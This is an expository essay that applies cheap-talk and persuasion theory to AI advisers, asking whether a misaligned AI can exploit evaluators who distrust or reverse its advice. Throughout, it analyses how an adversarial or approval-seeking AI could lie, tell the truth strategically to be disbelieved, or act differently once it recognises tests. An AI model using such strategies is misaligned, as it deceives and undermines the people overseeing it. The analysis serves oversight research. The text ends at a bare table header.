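# Can a capable AI exploit evaluators who systematically distrust it?

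## The sender, the evaluator and two models of communication

The theory of strategic communication, a branch of economics and game theory, studies situations in which one party knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the two may want different actions. Economists have worked on the theory since the early 1980s, usually with sellers, lobbyists or prosecutors as the advisers. In the last few years, some have modeled the adviser as an AI system. AI systems now advise on decisions where the person deciding cannot easily check the advice and often cannot tell whether the system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended.

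An evaluator, the person who receives the AI's advice and decides, may adopt a standing policy of distrust: acting against the AI's recommendations, giving its claims less weight, or no longer listening to it. Whether such a policy is safe depends on what the AI does once it has worked out the policy. The theory is useful here because it is mainly about speakers who anticipate how their listeners will react.

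### One software change

Suppose an AI knows whether a proposed software change is safe. The evaluator must approve or reject the change but has no way to check its safety. The change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The AI sends the message "safe" or "unsafe", and the evaluator then decides. The evaluator gets 1 for approving a safe change or rejecting an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise.

The AI is the *sender*, and the fact it knows is the *state*. The evaluator's probability that a change is safe before hearing the message is the *prior*, here 0.5. The probability after hearing it is the *posterior*, which depends on how the AI chooses its messages. An evaluator who knows this can calculate the posterior with Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI calls every safe change "safe" and also calls a quarter of the unsafe ones "safe". If 100 out of 200 changes are safe, the evaluator hears "safe" 125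 times, and it is true 100 of those times, so the posterior is 0.8. If the AI says "safe" every time, the posterior stays at 0.5.

A *decision rule* assigns to each message the evaluator might hear either a decision or a probability for each possible decision. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies, one for the AI and one for the evaluator, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. The evaluator's beliefs must also follow by Bayes' rule from how the AI actually behaves.

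Unlike equilibrium analysis, the *worst-case payoff* requires no assumption about the AI's goals. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) defines it for an adviser who reports truthfully with a known probability q, the *alignment probability*, and may otherwise send anything. A rule's worst-case payoff is q times what the rule earns against truthful reports, plus (1 − q) times the least it could earn against any pattern of messages. An evaluator who takes the AI at its word earns 1 from a truthful AI and 0 from one that always states the opposite of the truth, so the worst-case payoff is q. An evaluator who ignores the AI and always approves is right half the time whatever the AI sends, so the worst-case payoff is 0.5.

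### What a misaligned AI might want

"Want" here means whatever outcome the AI's choice of messages promotes, and the theory doesn't assume that the AI has an inner life. It matters a great deal which outcome that is, and "misaligned" covers at least three quite different cases.

An AI may have a *constant bias*, which means it cares about the same thing as the evaluator but always leans to one side by the same amount, like an adviser who always favours a slightly faster rollout. In the yes-or-no example, an AI that knows the state and leans only slightly towards approval still prefers to see unsafe changes rejected, so it always agrees with the evaluator. If it leans far enough to disagree, it prefers approval every time. A small bias therefore causes disagreement only when the decision is a matter of degree, such as how fast to roll out a change.

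A second possibility is an AI that wants the same decision in every state. For example, an approval-seeking AI always wants approval because its training rewarded it. If the evaluator believes what this AI says, the AI tells the truth about safe changes and lies about unsafe ones.

Finally, the AI may be adversarial, meaning that it wants the evaluator to approve unsafe changes and reject safe ones. It therefore lies to a trusting evaluator about both. When a change is unsafe, it sends such an evaluator the same message as the approval-seeking AI, so the two can be told apart only by their behaviour on safe changes.

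Dworczak and Smolin include the adversary out of caution, though it may seem far-fetched. A rule that holds up against an AI doing the most damage it can will also hold up against any other form of misalignment, so the evaluator does not have to guess which form it faces. They found no adversary in the general economic literature on partly truthful senders, where an untruthful sender usually wants the same decision in every state. The earlier model with an adversary that they cite is also about AI.

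That earlier model comes from *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), in which the misaligned AI's preferences are exactly opposite to the human's. The paper's opening example shows how much harm such an AI can do without contradicting what the human already knows. The human knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients. A trait divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the AI reports what share of each group needs treatment. In the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it, but the AI reports that nobody in that group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report is consistent with the 40% average, and the human treats the entire larger group, none of whom benefit. If each correct treatment scores 1 point and each mistaken one scores −1, the average result is −0.6 per patient, compared with 0 for treating nobody and 0.4 for following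 an honest AI's advice.

### Cheap talk

Economists call communication *cheap talk* when messages cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be checked. An AI's one-word verdict on a software change fits that description. The founding model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), has a sender with a constant bias.

The state is a number t, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the software setting, t is the share of users to whom the developers can safely release the change. The AI knows t and sends a message, and the evaluator then picks a release share a. The evaluator's loss is (a − t)², so its ideal choice is t. The AI's loss is (a − t − b)², where b is the bias. With b = 0.1, the AI would always like the release to reach ten percentage points more users than the evaluator would.

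This makes exact truth-telling unsustainable. If the evaluator took reports literally, the AI would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. An evaluator who expected this would subtract 0.1, giving the AI reason to add 0.2, and so on without end.

Vague reports can survive. Suppose the AI says only "low" when t is below some cut point c and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low" the evaluator picks the middle of the lower interval, c/2, and on hearing "high" the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. For the AI to stick to this pattern, it must be exactly indifferent between the two messages when t = c, so its favourite action there, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between the evaluator's two responses:

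(1 + 2c)/4 = c + 0.1, which gives c = 0.3.

The evaluator therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When t is 0.25, the AI's ideal choice is 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low". When t is 0.35, its ideal is 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, so it says "high". Neither the AI nor the evaluator would gain by deviating.

Could the AI convey more with three intervals? Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the general formula. Each interval must be longer than the one before it by 4b, and with N intervals the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. For b = 0.1 and N = 2 that is 0.3, as above. For N = 3 it is negative, so two intervals are the limit. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, and at 0.25 or more nothing gets through. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in their model has this interval form. (Their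 theorem is right, but the original proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired.)

Even this coarse report helps the evaluator, reducing its average squared error from 1/12 (about 0.083) with no information to 0.031. The AI's average loss is always the evaluator's plus b², so the AI also does better when more information gets across. It loses 0.041 on average with two intervals, but would lose only 0.01 if it could commit to reporting t exactly. The incentive to exaggerate therefore adds 0.031 to the AI's loss, more than the 0.01 that comes from the bias itself.

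There is always another equilibrium, in which the evaluator ignores every message. Economists call it *babbling*. The AI loses nothing by sending noise to an evaluator who will ignore it, and the evaluator is right to ignore noise. This holds whatever the AI wants, even if it is perfectly aligned. Total distrust can therefore be self-consistent even when it leaves unused information that both sides would have liked to use.

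Crawford and Sobel argued informally that one should expect the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024), describe a later criterion due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel: an equilibrium is suspect if the AI, in the state least favourable to its bias, would gain by proving that state to the evaluator. Here that state is t = 0, where the right share of users is zero and the AI would like 10%. Under babbling the evaluator releases to 50%, so the AI would gain by proving the state, and the criterion rules babbling out. In the two-interval equilibrium the evaluator releases to 15%, which is closer to 10% than the zero the AI would get by proving the state, so it has no reason to do so. The criterion seems reasonable, since an AI known to lean towards release is believable when it says "release to nobody". But it doesn't obviously apply to an evaluator who has resolved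 not to listen.

For the other two kinds of misalignment, cheap talk about a single yes-or-no decision achieves nothing. If one message won approval more often than another, the approval-seeking AI would send it in both states, so the message would carry no information. The evaluator can guarantee itself 0.5 against the adversarial AI by ignoring the messages, and the AI can prevent it from getting more by sending noise, so the evaluator gets exactly 0.5 in equilibrium.

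A sender that seeks approval can still convey useful information when it has more than one option to compare. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky works through, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which good the buyer takes, so it can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, an AI that wanted one of two software changes approved, no matter which, could credibly tell the evaluator which was better.

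Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models behave like Crawford and Sobel's sender by giving eight of them the state, the bias and the payoff formula. Instead of being vague, the models announced the state plus their bias, such as 0.6 for 0.5, which any receiver who knows the bias can undo by subtraction. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 82% of the available information about the state, while the best equilibrium allows 18%. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because at least some models can produce the strategic answer when prompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in anywhere from 20% to 99% of their messages. The simulated receiver also learned to decode whatever the models sent, which made vagueness unprofitable. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment does not show what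 these models would do when vagueness would increase their payoff.

### Bayesian persuasion

The biased AI would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what a sender could achieve if it could commit to any messaging policy, truthful or not, before learning the state.

Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge, with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, and chooses what investigation to run (which tests, which witnesses, which questions), but must by law report the full result. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation fully reveals the truth.

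The prosecutor can double that conviction rate. Take 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30, and also for 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge hears "guilty" 60 times and knows that it is true in half of those cases. A posterior of 0.5 is just enough to convict, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume ties are resolved in the sender's favor. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

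The prosecutor does not deceive the judge. Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average out to the prior, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor arranges the evidence so that the judge is certain when acquitting and only just persuaded when convicting, because certainty beyond the threshold would not help the prosecutor. The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Acquitting everyone yields 70 correct verdicts in 100, and with the investigation the judge correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

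The same calculation fits the software change after one adjustment to the stakes. With equal penalties for both mistakes and a prior of 0.5, the evaluator is already indifferent, so the approval-seeking AI doesn't need to persuade it. The payoffs used here therefore come from *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2020), which uses a judge with a prior of one half. Approving a safe change earns 1, approving an unsafe one loses 2, and rejecting earns 0. The evaluator approves only if the probability that the change is safe is at least 2/3. An approval-seeking AI that could commit to a reporting rule would call every safe change "safe" and half of the unsafe ones too. The posterior after "safe" is then 2/3, and 75% of changes win approval. The evaluator's average payoff is 0, the same as from rejecting everything.

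Under cheap talk, this AI would get no approvals. If saying "safe" won approval, the AI would say it about every change, so the posterior would stay at 0.5 and the evaluator would reject. The approval rate rises from 0 to 75% only because the AI can commit to admitting half of the unsafe cases.

### Can an AI commit itself?

*Commitment* here means that the sender fixes its policy before it learns the state and cannot depart from it afterwards, and that the evaluator knows the policy. *Information Bargaining* (2025) uses the last condition to distinguish commitment from cheap talk, in which the receiver does not know the signalling scheme in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow list human settings where the commitment assumption is roughly right, such as a school's published grading policy or a drug trial registered before the first patient enrols.

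There is a decent case for adding AI systems to the list. A deployed model with fixed weights is a fixed policy that maps each input to probabilities over outputs. An evaluator can run it thousands of times on software changes whose safety is already known and count how often it labels the unsafe ones safe, which no judge can do with a prosecutor. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning from human feedback, by rewarding a model for text that human raters prefer, shapes its output into a signal designed to persuade. On that view, persuasion describes such a system better than cheap talk does.

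Hasani Balyani and colleagues take the opposite view, that an AI adviser speaks after seeing the case in front of it and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. Fudenberg and Liang also assume that senders cannot commit and can lie outright. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) applies persuasion theory to dialogues between language models. It says the assumption of prior commitment limits how far the theory applies to open-ended conversation, and it has the persuading model state its scheme in the dialogue itself.

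Much of this disagreement goes away once we distinguish a fixed policy from one the evaluator knows. Training may well produce a fixed and persuasive policy, but the judge's 60% depends on the judge knowing the false-positive rate. Persuasion theory fairly describes an AI whose weights do not change, whose test cases resemble its real ones, and which cannot tell tests from real use. If the AI can recognise tests, its policy is just as fixed, but the evaluator has measured only how it behaves when tested. Its claims about real software changes are then much closer to cheap talk.

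Some models fall between these two. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues its official report with some known probability and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. The firm reading the message cannot tell which it has received. Dworczak and Smolin's model of an adviser is closely related, since they show that it is equivalent to one in which a hostile sender has committed to telling the truth with probability q.

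So far only the sender has bound itself. The evaluator can do so too, by fixing in advance how it will respond to each message, and economists study that arrangement under the name of *delegation*. Following Wolitzky's comparison:

| Model | Does the AI commit to a messaging policy? | Does the evaluator commit to a decision rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | No |
| Bayesian persuasion | Yes | No |
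| Delegation | No | Yes |

A standing rule of distrust belongs in the bottom row. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can gain no more from any form of communication than it gains under full commitment. This limits the approval-seeking AI to 75% approval if the evaluator draws the correct inference from each message, but an evaluator following a fixed rule may not. An evaluator who believes every message will approve 100% of changes if the AI always says "safe". The limit also need not hold for an evaluator who does the opposite of what the AI says, or who moves only part of the way towards its claims, because these are fixed responses to messages too. What can the AI bring about if it knows the evaluator's rule of distrust?

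## Evaluators who do the opposite of what the AI says

An evaluator who is convinced that an AI lies might adopt a *contrarian rule*, which is to always act on the opposite of what the AI says. In the software example, a contrarian rejects every change the AI calls "safe" and approves every change it calls "unsafe". If the AI always states the opposite of the truth and never changes this habit, the contrarian approves all the safe changes and rejects all the unsafe ones.

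Doing the opposite of what the AI says stops working once the AI knows the evaluator is doing this. An adversarial AI that wants an unsafe change approved truthfully calls it "unsafe", and the evaluator approves it. In this *strategic reversal*, the AI says the opposite of what it would tell a trusting evaluator because it expects not to be believed. If the AI does this for every change, the evaluator gets every decision wrong even though the AI always tells the truth.

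### Reversal leaves the AI's options unchanged

If an evaluator follows a fixed rule that assigns a decision to each message, an AI that knows the rule can choose among decisions by choosing what to say. A decision is *reachable* if some message triggers it. A trusting evaluator approves when the AI says "safe" and rejects when it says "unsafe", while a contrarian does the reverse. Both decisions are reachable in either case, so the AI looks at the state, picks the decision it prefers, and sends the word that produces it.

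The proof takes one line. Let r(m) be the decision that the rule r attaches to message m, let D(r) be the set of reachable decisions, and let u(d, t) be the AI's payoff from decision d in state t. The best the AI can do in state t is

max over messages m of u(r(m), t) = max over decisions d in D(r) of u(d, t).

Messages do not appear on the right-hand side, so two rules with the same reachable decisions give the AI the same power, whatever it wants. Replacing u with the evaluator's payoff and the maximum with a minimum gives the worst case, which shows that the two rules are also equally exposed to an adversary. If the rule responds at random, the proof still holds with probabilities of approval in place of decisions.

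Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, rely on the same fact in a model of an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker (here, the evaluator). Payoffs depend only on which decision follows each state, so they don't change if the evaluator swaps two words and the expert swaps them too. They also prove more generally that the expert gains no new power if the evaluator scrambles each message in some fixed way, perhaps randomly, before applying its old rule. The expert could have achieved the same results under the old rule by scrambling the messages itself. Scrambling may reduce what the expert can achieve, but a swap doesn't, because the expert can undo it by swapping the words again.

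Randomly reversing the AI's message reduces the AI's power over the evaluator, but only by making the evaluator's decision depend less on the message. Suppose the evaluator reverses the message with probability p and believes it otherwise. An adversarial AI that knows p can hold the evaluator's accuracy to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The evaluator does best at p = 0.5, where it is right half the time and its decision no longer depends on the message.

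Kivinen and Kuzmics show that the most an evaluator can guarantee itself in any cheap-talk game is what it would get from the best single decision given the prior. This is because the sender can always send the same message in every state, and the evaluator then responds the same way every time. In the software example, the most the evaluator can guarantee is the 0.5 it gets by ignoring the AI.

### When reversal pays

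The table gives the share of correct decisions in the software example for three evaluators and three kinds of AI.

| Evaluator's rule | Liar who does not adapt | Adversary who knows the rule | Honest with probability q, otherwise such an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | 0 | 0 | q |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The contrarian's score of zero against the partly honest AI is the worst in the table, since believing the AI and ignoring it both do better there. The honest AI tells the truth, and so does the adversary, because it sees the contrarian rule. The contrarian acts against what it is told, so it is wrong every time, and a more trustworthy AI (a higher q) doesn't help it.

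Reversing the AI's advice only some of the time doesn't fix the rule. Suppose the evaluator reverses with probability p and the AI is honest with probability q. If p is above one half, honest reports lead to the right decision with probability 1 − p, and an adversarial AI can hold accuracy to 1 − p too, so accuracy is below one half whatever q is. If p is below one half, accuracy is q + p(1 − 2q). This rises with p only when q is below one half, and the evaluator then does best at p = 0.5, which amounts to ignoring the AI. So against an AI that may be honest and otherwise anticipates the rule, believing it does at least as well as reversing if q is above one half, and ignoring it does at least as well if q is below.

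The remaining case is a liar who does not adapt. Suppose a share n of the AIs an evaluator might face are such liars, and the rest are either honest or adversaries who know the rule. The contrarian is right with probability n, so doing the opposite of what the AI says beats ignoring it only if n is above one half. The evaluator must therefore think it more likely than not both that the AI is lying and that it will keep lying in the same way after the evaluator stops believing it. Evidence that an AI is deceptive supports only the first of these claims, and if the deception was skilful, it is probably evidence against the second.

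An AI that keeps lying is useful to a contrarian only if its lies depend on the truth. The approval-seeking AI calls every change "safe", so a contrarian rejects everything, which it could have done without the AI. With the unequal stakes used earlier (1 for approving a safe change, −2 for an unsafe one, 0 for rejecting), the contrarian earns 0, while a believer loses 0.5 per change on average. But if the approval-seeking AI learns the contrarian's rule, it calls every change "unsafe" and gets them all approved, so the contrarian also loses 0.5 per change on average, whereas always rejecting would still earn 0.

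### Where the argument could break

The proof assumes that the AI knows the rule, that it loses nothing by sending a message, and that it can send any message in any state. The table also assumes two options, so that "the opposite" has a clear meaning. Each of these assumptions can fail, which raises the question of whether a contrarian gains when one does.

An AI that does not know whether an evaluator will believe or reverse its messages has to guess. If an adversarial AI thinks it will more likely be believed, it lies, and an evaluator who secretly reverses every message gets everything right. The same evaluator gets everything wrong if the AI thinks reversal is more likely and tells the truth. Secrecy therefore helps the evaluator only when the AI expects to be believed, and a standing rule is hard to keep secret because the AI can send each message once and watch what the evaluator does.

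A sender can also guess correctly, without having seen any past decisions, that a receiver will do the opposite of what a signal suggests. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) takes an example from Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by the easy Main Road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lies in wait on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a bluff, takes the Huarong Road, and runs into the ambush. The fires truthfully signaled where Kongming was, and the ambush worked because he expected Cao Cao to believe the opposite.

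If messages are costly to the sender, the effect on the relabelling argument depends on the type of cost. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) separates two types. A *lying cost* rises with the distance between the sender's words and the words that the language prescribes for the truth. A *deception cost* rises with the distance between what the receiver ends up believing and what the sender knows. The relabelling argument still holds under a deception cost, because that cost depends on the evaluator's beliefs and not on the words that produced them.

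Penalizing false statements makes a contrarian easier to exploit than a believer. Suppose an adversarial AI gains 1 from each wrong decision and loses k for each false statement. If k is above 1, the AI no longer benefits from lying to a believer, so it tells the truth and the believer is always right. But it can mislead a contrarian with true statements, which carry no penalty, so the contrarian is always wrong however large k is.

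The approval-seeking AI's messages carry no information when sending them doesn't affect its payoff. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) shows that messages from senders in this position regain some information if the amount a sender loses by sending them differs between types, however slightly. If the AI lost slightly more by calling a change "safe" when the change was unsafe, the word "safe" could become weak evidence of safety, which a contrarian would misread as evidence of danger.

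The AI may be unable to send some messages in some states. Suppose it can call a change "safe" only if the change has passed a test that every unsafe change fails, but it can call any change "unsafe". An adversary can make a believer reject safe changes by calling them "unsafe", but it cannot get an unsafe change approved, so the believer is right half the time. A contrarian rejects changes the AI calls "safe" and approves those it calls "unsafe", so the adversary can make every decision wrong by labeling every change correctly. As with lying costs, the restriction makes it easier to tell the truth than to lie, which helps only evaluators who lean toward believing the AI. A contrarian would benefit if true statements were harder to make than false ones, but that is uncommon.

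Finally, reversing the AI's advice helps less when there are more than two options. Suppose an evaluator must release one of ten changes, and exactly one is safe. If the AI recommends number 7, "the opposite" is only "not number 7", so assume the contrarian picks at random from the other nine. If the AI is a liar who names a wrong change at random and does not adapt, the contrarian finds the safe one with probability 1/9, or about 11%, compared with 10% for ignoring the AI and picking at random from all ten. If the AI is honest, or is an adversary who knows the contrarian's rule, it names the safe change and the contrarian never releases it. Reversal therefore beats ignoring the AI only if the chance that the AI is a liar who will not adapt is above 90%, compared with 50% when there are two options.

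The random version limits an AI that wants one particular change released. If it wants number 3, it can raise the probability of that to 1/9 at most. But it can still block any single change with certainty by recommending it. If the evaluator uses a fixed rule instead, such as taking the next number on the list, the AI can again get any of the ten changes released. It gets number 3 by recommending number 2. The same happens when the decision is a matter of degree. A contrarian might respond to a recommended release share of 0.6 by choosing 0.4. An AI with a bias of 0.1 that knows the right share is 0.5 would then recommend 0.4 and get the 0.6 it wants.

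### A helpful AI has to lie

The third column of the table assumes that an honest AI tells the truth regardless of how the evaluator uses its answer. An aligned AI that cares about the decision and knows the evaluator's rule would instead call a safe change "unsafe" to get it past a contrarian. If it always reverses its labels this way, the contrarian makes the right decision every time, as the relabelling result implies.

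In Bertomeu and Cheynel's terms, a helpful AI facing a contrarian evaluator lies without deceiving, because its false statements lead the evaluator to the right answer. An adversary facing the same evaluator deceives without lying. A reader of the two transcripts would see only false statements from the helpful AI and none from the adversary.

This is a problem for an evaluator who also wants the AI to be honest, because an AI that never states a falsehood cannot help a contrarian. An AI that is only penalized for lying will help if its gain from a correct decision outweighs the penalty. With the payoffs above, a helpful AI gains 1 from a correct decision and loses k per false statement, so once k exceeds 1 it tells the truth and the contrarian gets everything wrong. The same penalty that would protect a believer from the adversary therefore stops a helpful AI from helping a contrarian.

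*Truth and Deception* presents a model in which the two sides can settle on an inverted language. The sender observes a noisy figure for the truth and issues a report. It always wants the receiver's estimate to be higher, but faces both a lying cost and a deception cost. In the ordinary equilibrium, a higher report raises the receiver's estimate. In the inverted one, the sender reports lower figures when the truth is higher, and a higher report lowers the receiver's estimate. Bertomeu and Cheynel call the inverted equilibrium counterintuitive and leave it to an appendix. As the deception cost grows, the ordinary equilibrium comes close to revealing everything the sender knows, while the inverted one decays into babbling, where reports carry no information. This happens because the lying cost pulls each report towards its literal meaning, which cancels the information in an inverted language.

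### Talk between enemies

A contrarian rule also cannot be part of an equilibrium with an adversarial AI. If the evaluator does the opposite of what the AI says, the AI will tell the truth. The evaluator would then do better to believe it, but once the evaluator does, the AI would do better to lie, which makes the contrarian rule the better choice again.

In any *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an adversary's cheap talk conveys nothing in equilibrium. If the message did carry information, the receiver's best response to it would raise the receiver's payoff and lower the sender's by the same amount, so the sender would do better to send noise. Crawford sets out this argument but notes that it conflicts with real life, where people regularly use cheap talk to try to deceive their enemies and often succeed.

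Vincent Crawford, who co-authored the 1982 cheap-talk model, proposes an explanation in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001, published 2003). In his example, D-Day, the Allies attack either Calais or Normandy, and the Germans defend one of them. Attacking Calais undefended is worth a to the Allies, where a is greater than 1 because Calais is the easier target. Attacking Normandy undefended is worth 1, attacking a defended place is worth 0, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. Before attacking, the Allies send a message about where they will land. The message has no direct effect on either side's payoff.

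If everyone reasons perfectly, the message has no effect and both sides randomize. The Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability, and the Allies gain a/(1 + a) on average. With a = 1.4, the value Crawford uses for illustration, the probability is about 42% and the average gain is about 0.58.

Crawford adds players who reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest attacker tells the truth. An attacker who expects to be believed will lie, and one who expects the defender to see through that lie will tell the truth. Any number of steps makes an attacker either a *Truthteller* or a *Liar*. All of them attack Calais, the bigger prize, so they differ only in what they say. The same reasoning makes defenders either *Believers* or *Inverters*, and an Inverter is a contrarian in the sense used here. Crawford also includes *Sophisticated* attackers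 and defenders, who know how common each type is, but not which type they are facing, and respond as well as they can.

When Sophisticated players are rare enough, a Sophisticated attacker sends the message that fools whichever unsophisticated defender is more common, the Believer or the Inverter. It also has to choose a target. Suppose 45% of defenders are Believers, 15% are Inverters and 40% are Sophisticated. The attacker could announce Normandy and attack Calais, which wins 1.4 against each Believer, or 0.63 on average. Or it could announce Calais and attack Normandy, which wins 1 against each Believer and each Sophisticated defender, or 0.85 on average.

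The second plan also beats the Sophisticated defenders, because they always guard Calais. Most attackers are unsophisticated and heading there, and a Sophisticated defender would rather lose 1 to a few sophisticated attackers than 1.4 to many unsophisticated ones. It takes this risk knowingly, so it isn't exactly fooled when it loses. On Crawford's account, this is why the Allies feinted at Calais and landed at Normandy rather than the reverse, which would have been worth more if it had worked.

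In general, the attacker attacks Calais if a times the share of the more common unsophisticated type, plus the share of the rarer one, exceeds 1. Crawford considers a population with three Believers for every Inverter and three Liars for every Truthteller. In this population, with a = 1.4, the attacker switches to announcing Normandy and attacking Calais once Believers make up more than 58% of defenders. The feint at Calais also requires that fewer than about 26% of attackers are Sophisticated.

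His formulas show what happens to a contrarian. Let 60% of attackers be Liars, 20% Truthtellers and 20% Sophisticated, and compare the defenders' average losses before and after Believers and Inverters trade places:

| Defender | 45% Believers, 15% Inverters | 15% Believers, 45% Inverters |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| Inverter | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Sophisticated (always guards Calais) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

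Inverters do much better than Believers in both cases because three fifths of these attackers are Liars who do not adapt, so the result is not a strong point in favour of distrust. A defender who disregards the message does better than either. When Inverters become more common than Believers, the Sophisticated attackers switch to announcing Normandy and attacking it. Inverters act against this true message, and their average loss rises from 0.28 to 0.48.

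In Crawford's model, the sender's message is about its own plans, and both sides then act. In the software example, the message is about a fact and only the evaluator acts, but the rule about the more common type still applies. An adversary that advises many evaluators and cannot tell them apart lies if most of those who respond to it are believers, and tells the truth if most are contrarians. Contrarians are therefore always right when they are in the minority and always wrong when they are in the majority, so reversing the advice stops working if enough evaluators do it. Laboratory experiments could measure how often real senders switch to the truth for this reason.

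### When mixed strategies protect everyone

Crawford's model also has a region where unsophisticated players suffer no special harm. In this region, neither Believers nor Inverters make up more than 1/(1 + a) of defenders, which is 42% when a = 1.4. There must also be enough Sophisticated attackers: more than a times the number of Truthtellers if Believers outnumber Inverters, or more than a times the number of Liars if Inverters outnumber Believers.

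Under these conditions the Sophisticated players on both sides randomize. The attacker is indifferent between the two targets only if 42% of all defenders guard Normandy after either message. The Believers guard Normandy after the message "Normandy", and the Inverters guard it after "Calais". If either group is smaller than 42% of defenders, Sophisticated defenders can make up the difference after that message. If Believers are more than 42%, nobody can compensate for them and the attacker can exploit them. Sophisticated attackers also randomize to cancel out what defenders could gain from the predictable attackers.

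Every type of attacker then gains 0.58 on average and every type of defender loses 0.58, the same as if everyone were perfectly rational. Inverters lose less than this in the table above because the attackers there were mostly predictable, but here they no longer do worse than Sophisticated defenders. Crawford suggests that populations may drift into this region, because Sophisticated types do better outside it and so should become more common until their advantage disappears. This is limited comfort for a contrarian, because it depends on other evaluators not being contrarians and responding in a way that offsets the contrarian's rule.

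### Feints that cost something

Crawford was responding to an earlier model by Hendricks and McAfee, in which misleading an enemy uses up resources. Their paper, *Feints* (2006), also starts from the Normandy landings. The Allies invented an army group under George Patton and equipped it with plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks. They kept dropping two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy even after the invasion had begun, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais waiting. Crawford objects that the deception used few resources compared with the forces involved, so a model in which messages use none is the better approximation. Hendricks and McAfee's model still matters here because it shows how a contrarian affects a sender who has to use resources to deceive.

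In this model an attacker divides a fixed force between two places, one of which matters more to it. The defender doesn't know which, and sees only a signal pointing to one of them. The more force the attacker sends to a place, the more likely the signal is to point there, and if it sends everything to one place, the signal always points there. The attacker wants to concentrate on the place it cares about more and have the defender go to the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this *inverted signalling*, and it is also the adversarial AI's aim. Their main example was poker, where a player wants to seem strong with a weak hand and weak with a strong one.

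Ignoring the signal is no longer an equilibrium, because if the defender ignored it, the attacker would stop wasting force on diversions and concentrate on its real target, and the signal would then be worth following.

The attacker's strategy depends on how revealing the signal is. When the signal is noisy, the attacker always makes a small diversion and keeps more than half its force for the real target. When the signal is revealing, a small diversion doesn't fool the defender. Always making a large one would fail too, because the defender would learn that the signal points to the decoy. So the attacker randomizes, sometimes committing everything to the real target and sometimes sending more than half its force to the decoy. In both cases, the defender knows the signal may be a trick, but its best policy is still to send more than half its own force to the place the signal indicates. That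 share approaches three quarters as the signal becomes almost perfectly revealing.

Hendricks and McAfee rule out a contrarian defender. If the defender sends more force to the place that the signal does *not* indicate, the attacker has no reason to divert anything. It commits everything to its real target, so the signal is accurate and the defender should have followed it. Suppose the attacker cares about only one of the places, and its payoff is its own force there minus the defender's. If the defender ignores the signal and splits its force equally, the attacker gets 0.5 by committing everything to that place. If the defender sends all its force where the signal points, the attacker gets less than 0.5, because to mislead the defender it must divert part of its own force or accept that the trick may fail. If the defender always goes to the opposite place, the attacker gets 1, the highest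 payoff in the model, without diverting any force.

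## Telling the truth in order to be disbelieved

Telling the truth in order to be disbelieved takes one more step of reasoning than lying, because the sender has to foresee the disbelief. Crawford assumes that his Sophisticated attackers do this. To find out whether real people do, economists have mostly used a small laboratory game that Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005.

Two options, A and B, each pay one sum to the sender and another to the *receiver*, the experimenters' name for the person in the evaluator's role. Only the sender knows the sums. The sender must say either that A will earn the receiver more or that B will, and the receiver then picks an option for both of them. Gneezy counted every false message as deception and found that people lied more when they gained more by it and when it cost the receiver less.

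In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007; journal version 2009) objected that this count leaves out everyone who tells the truth hoping the receiver will do the opposite. In the study, 285 pairs of people played the game in Jena, Germany. Option A was always better for the receiver and B for the sender, but the amounts differed between three treatments. After sending the message, each sender said which option they expected the receiver to choose. Another 68 pairs of teams of two or three people later played the same game.

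| If the receiver picks B instead of A | Sender gains €1, receiver loses €1 | Sender gains €1, receiver loses €10 | Sender gains €10, receiver loses €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
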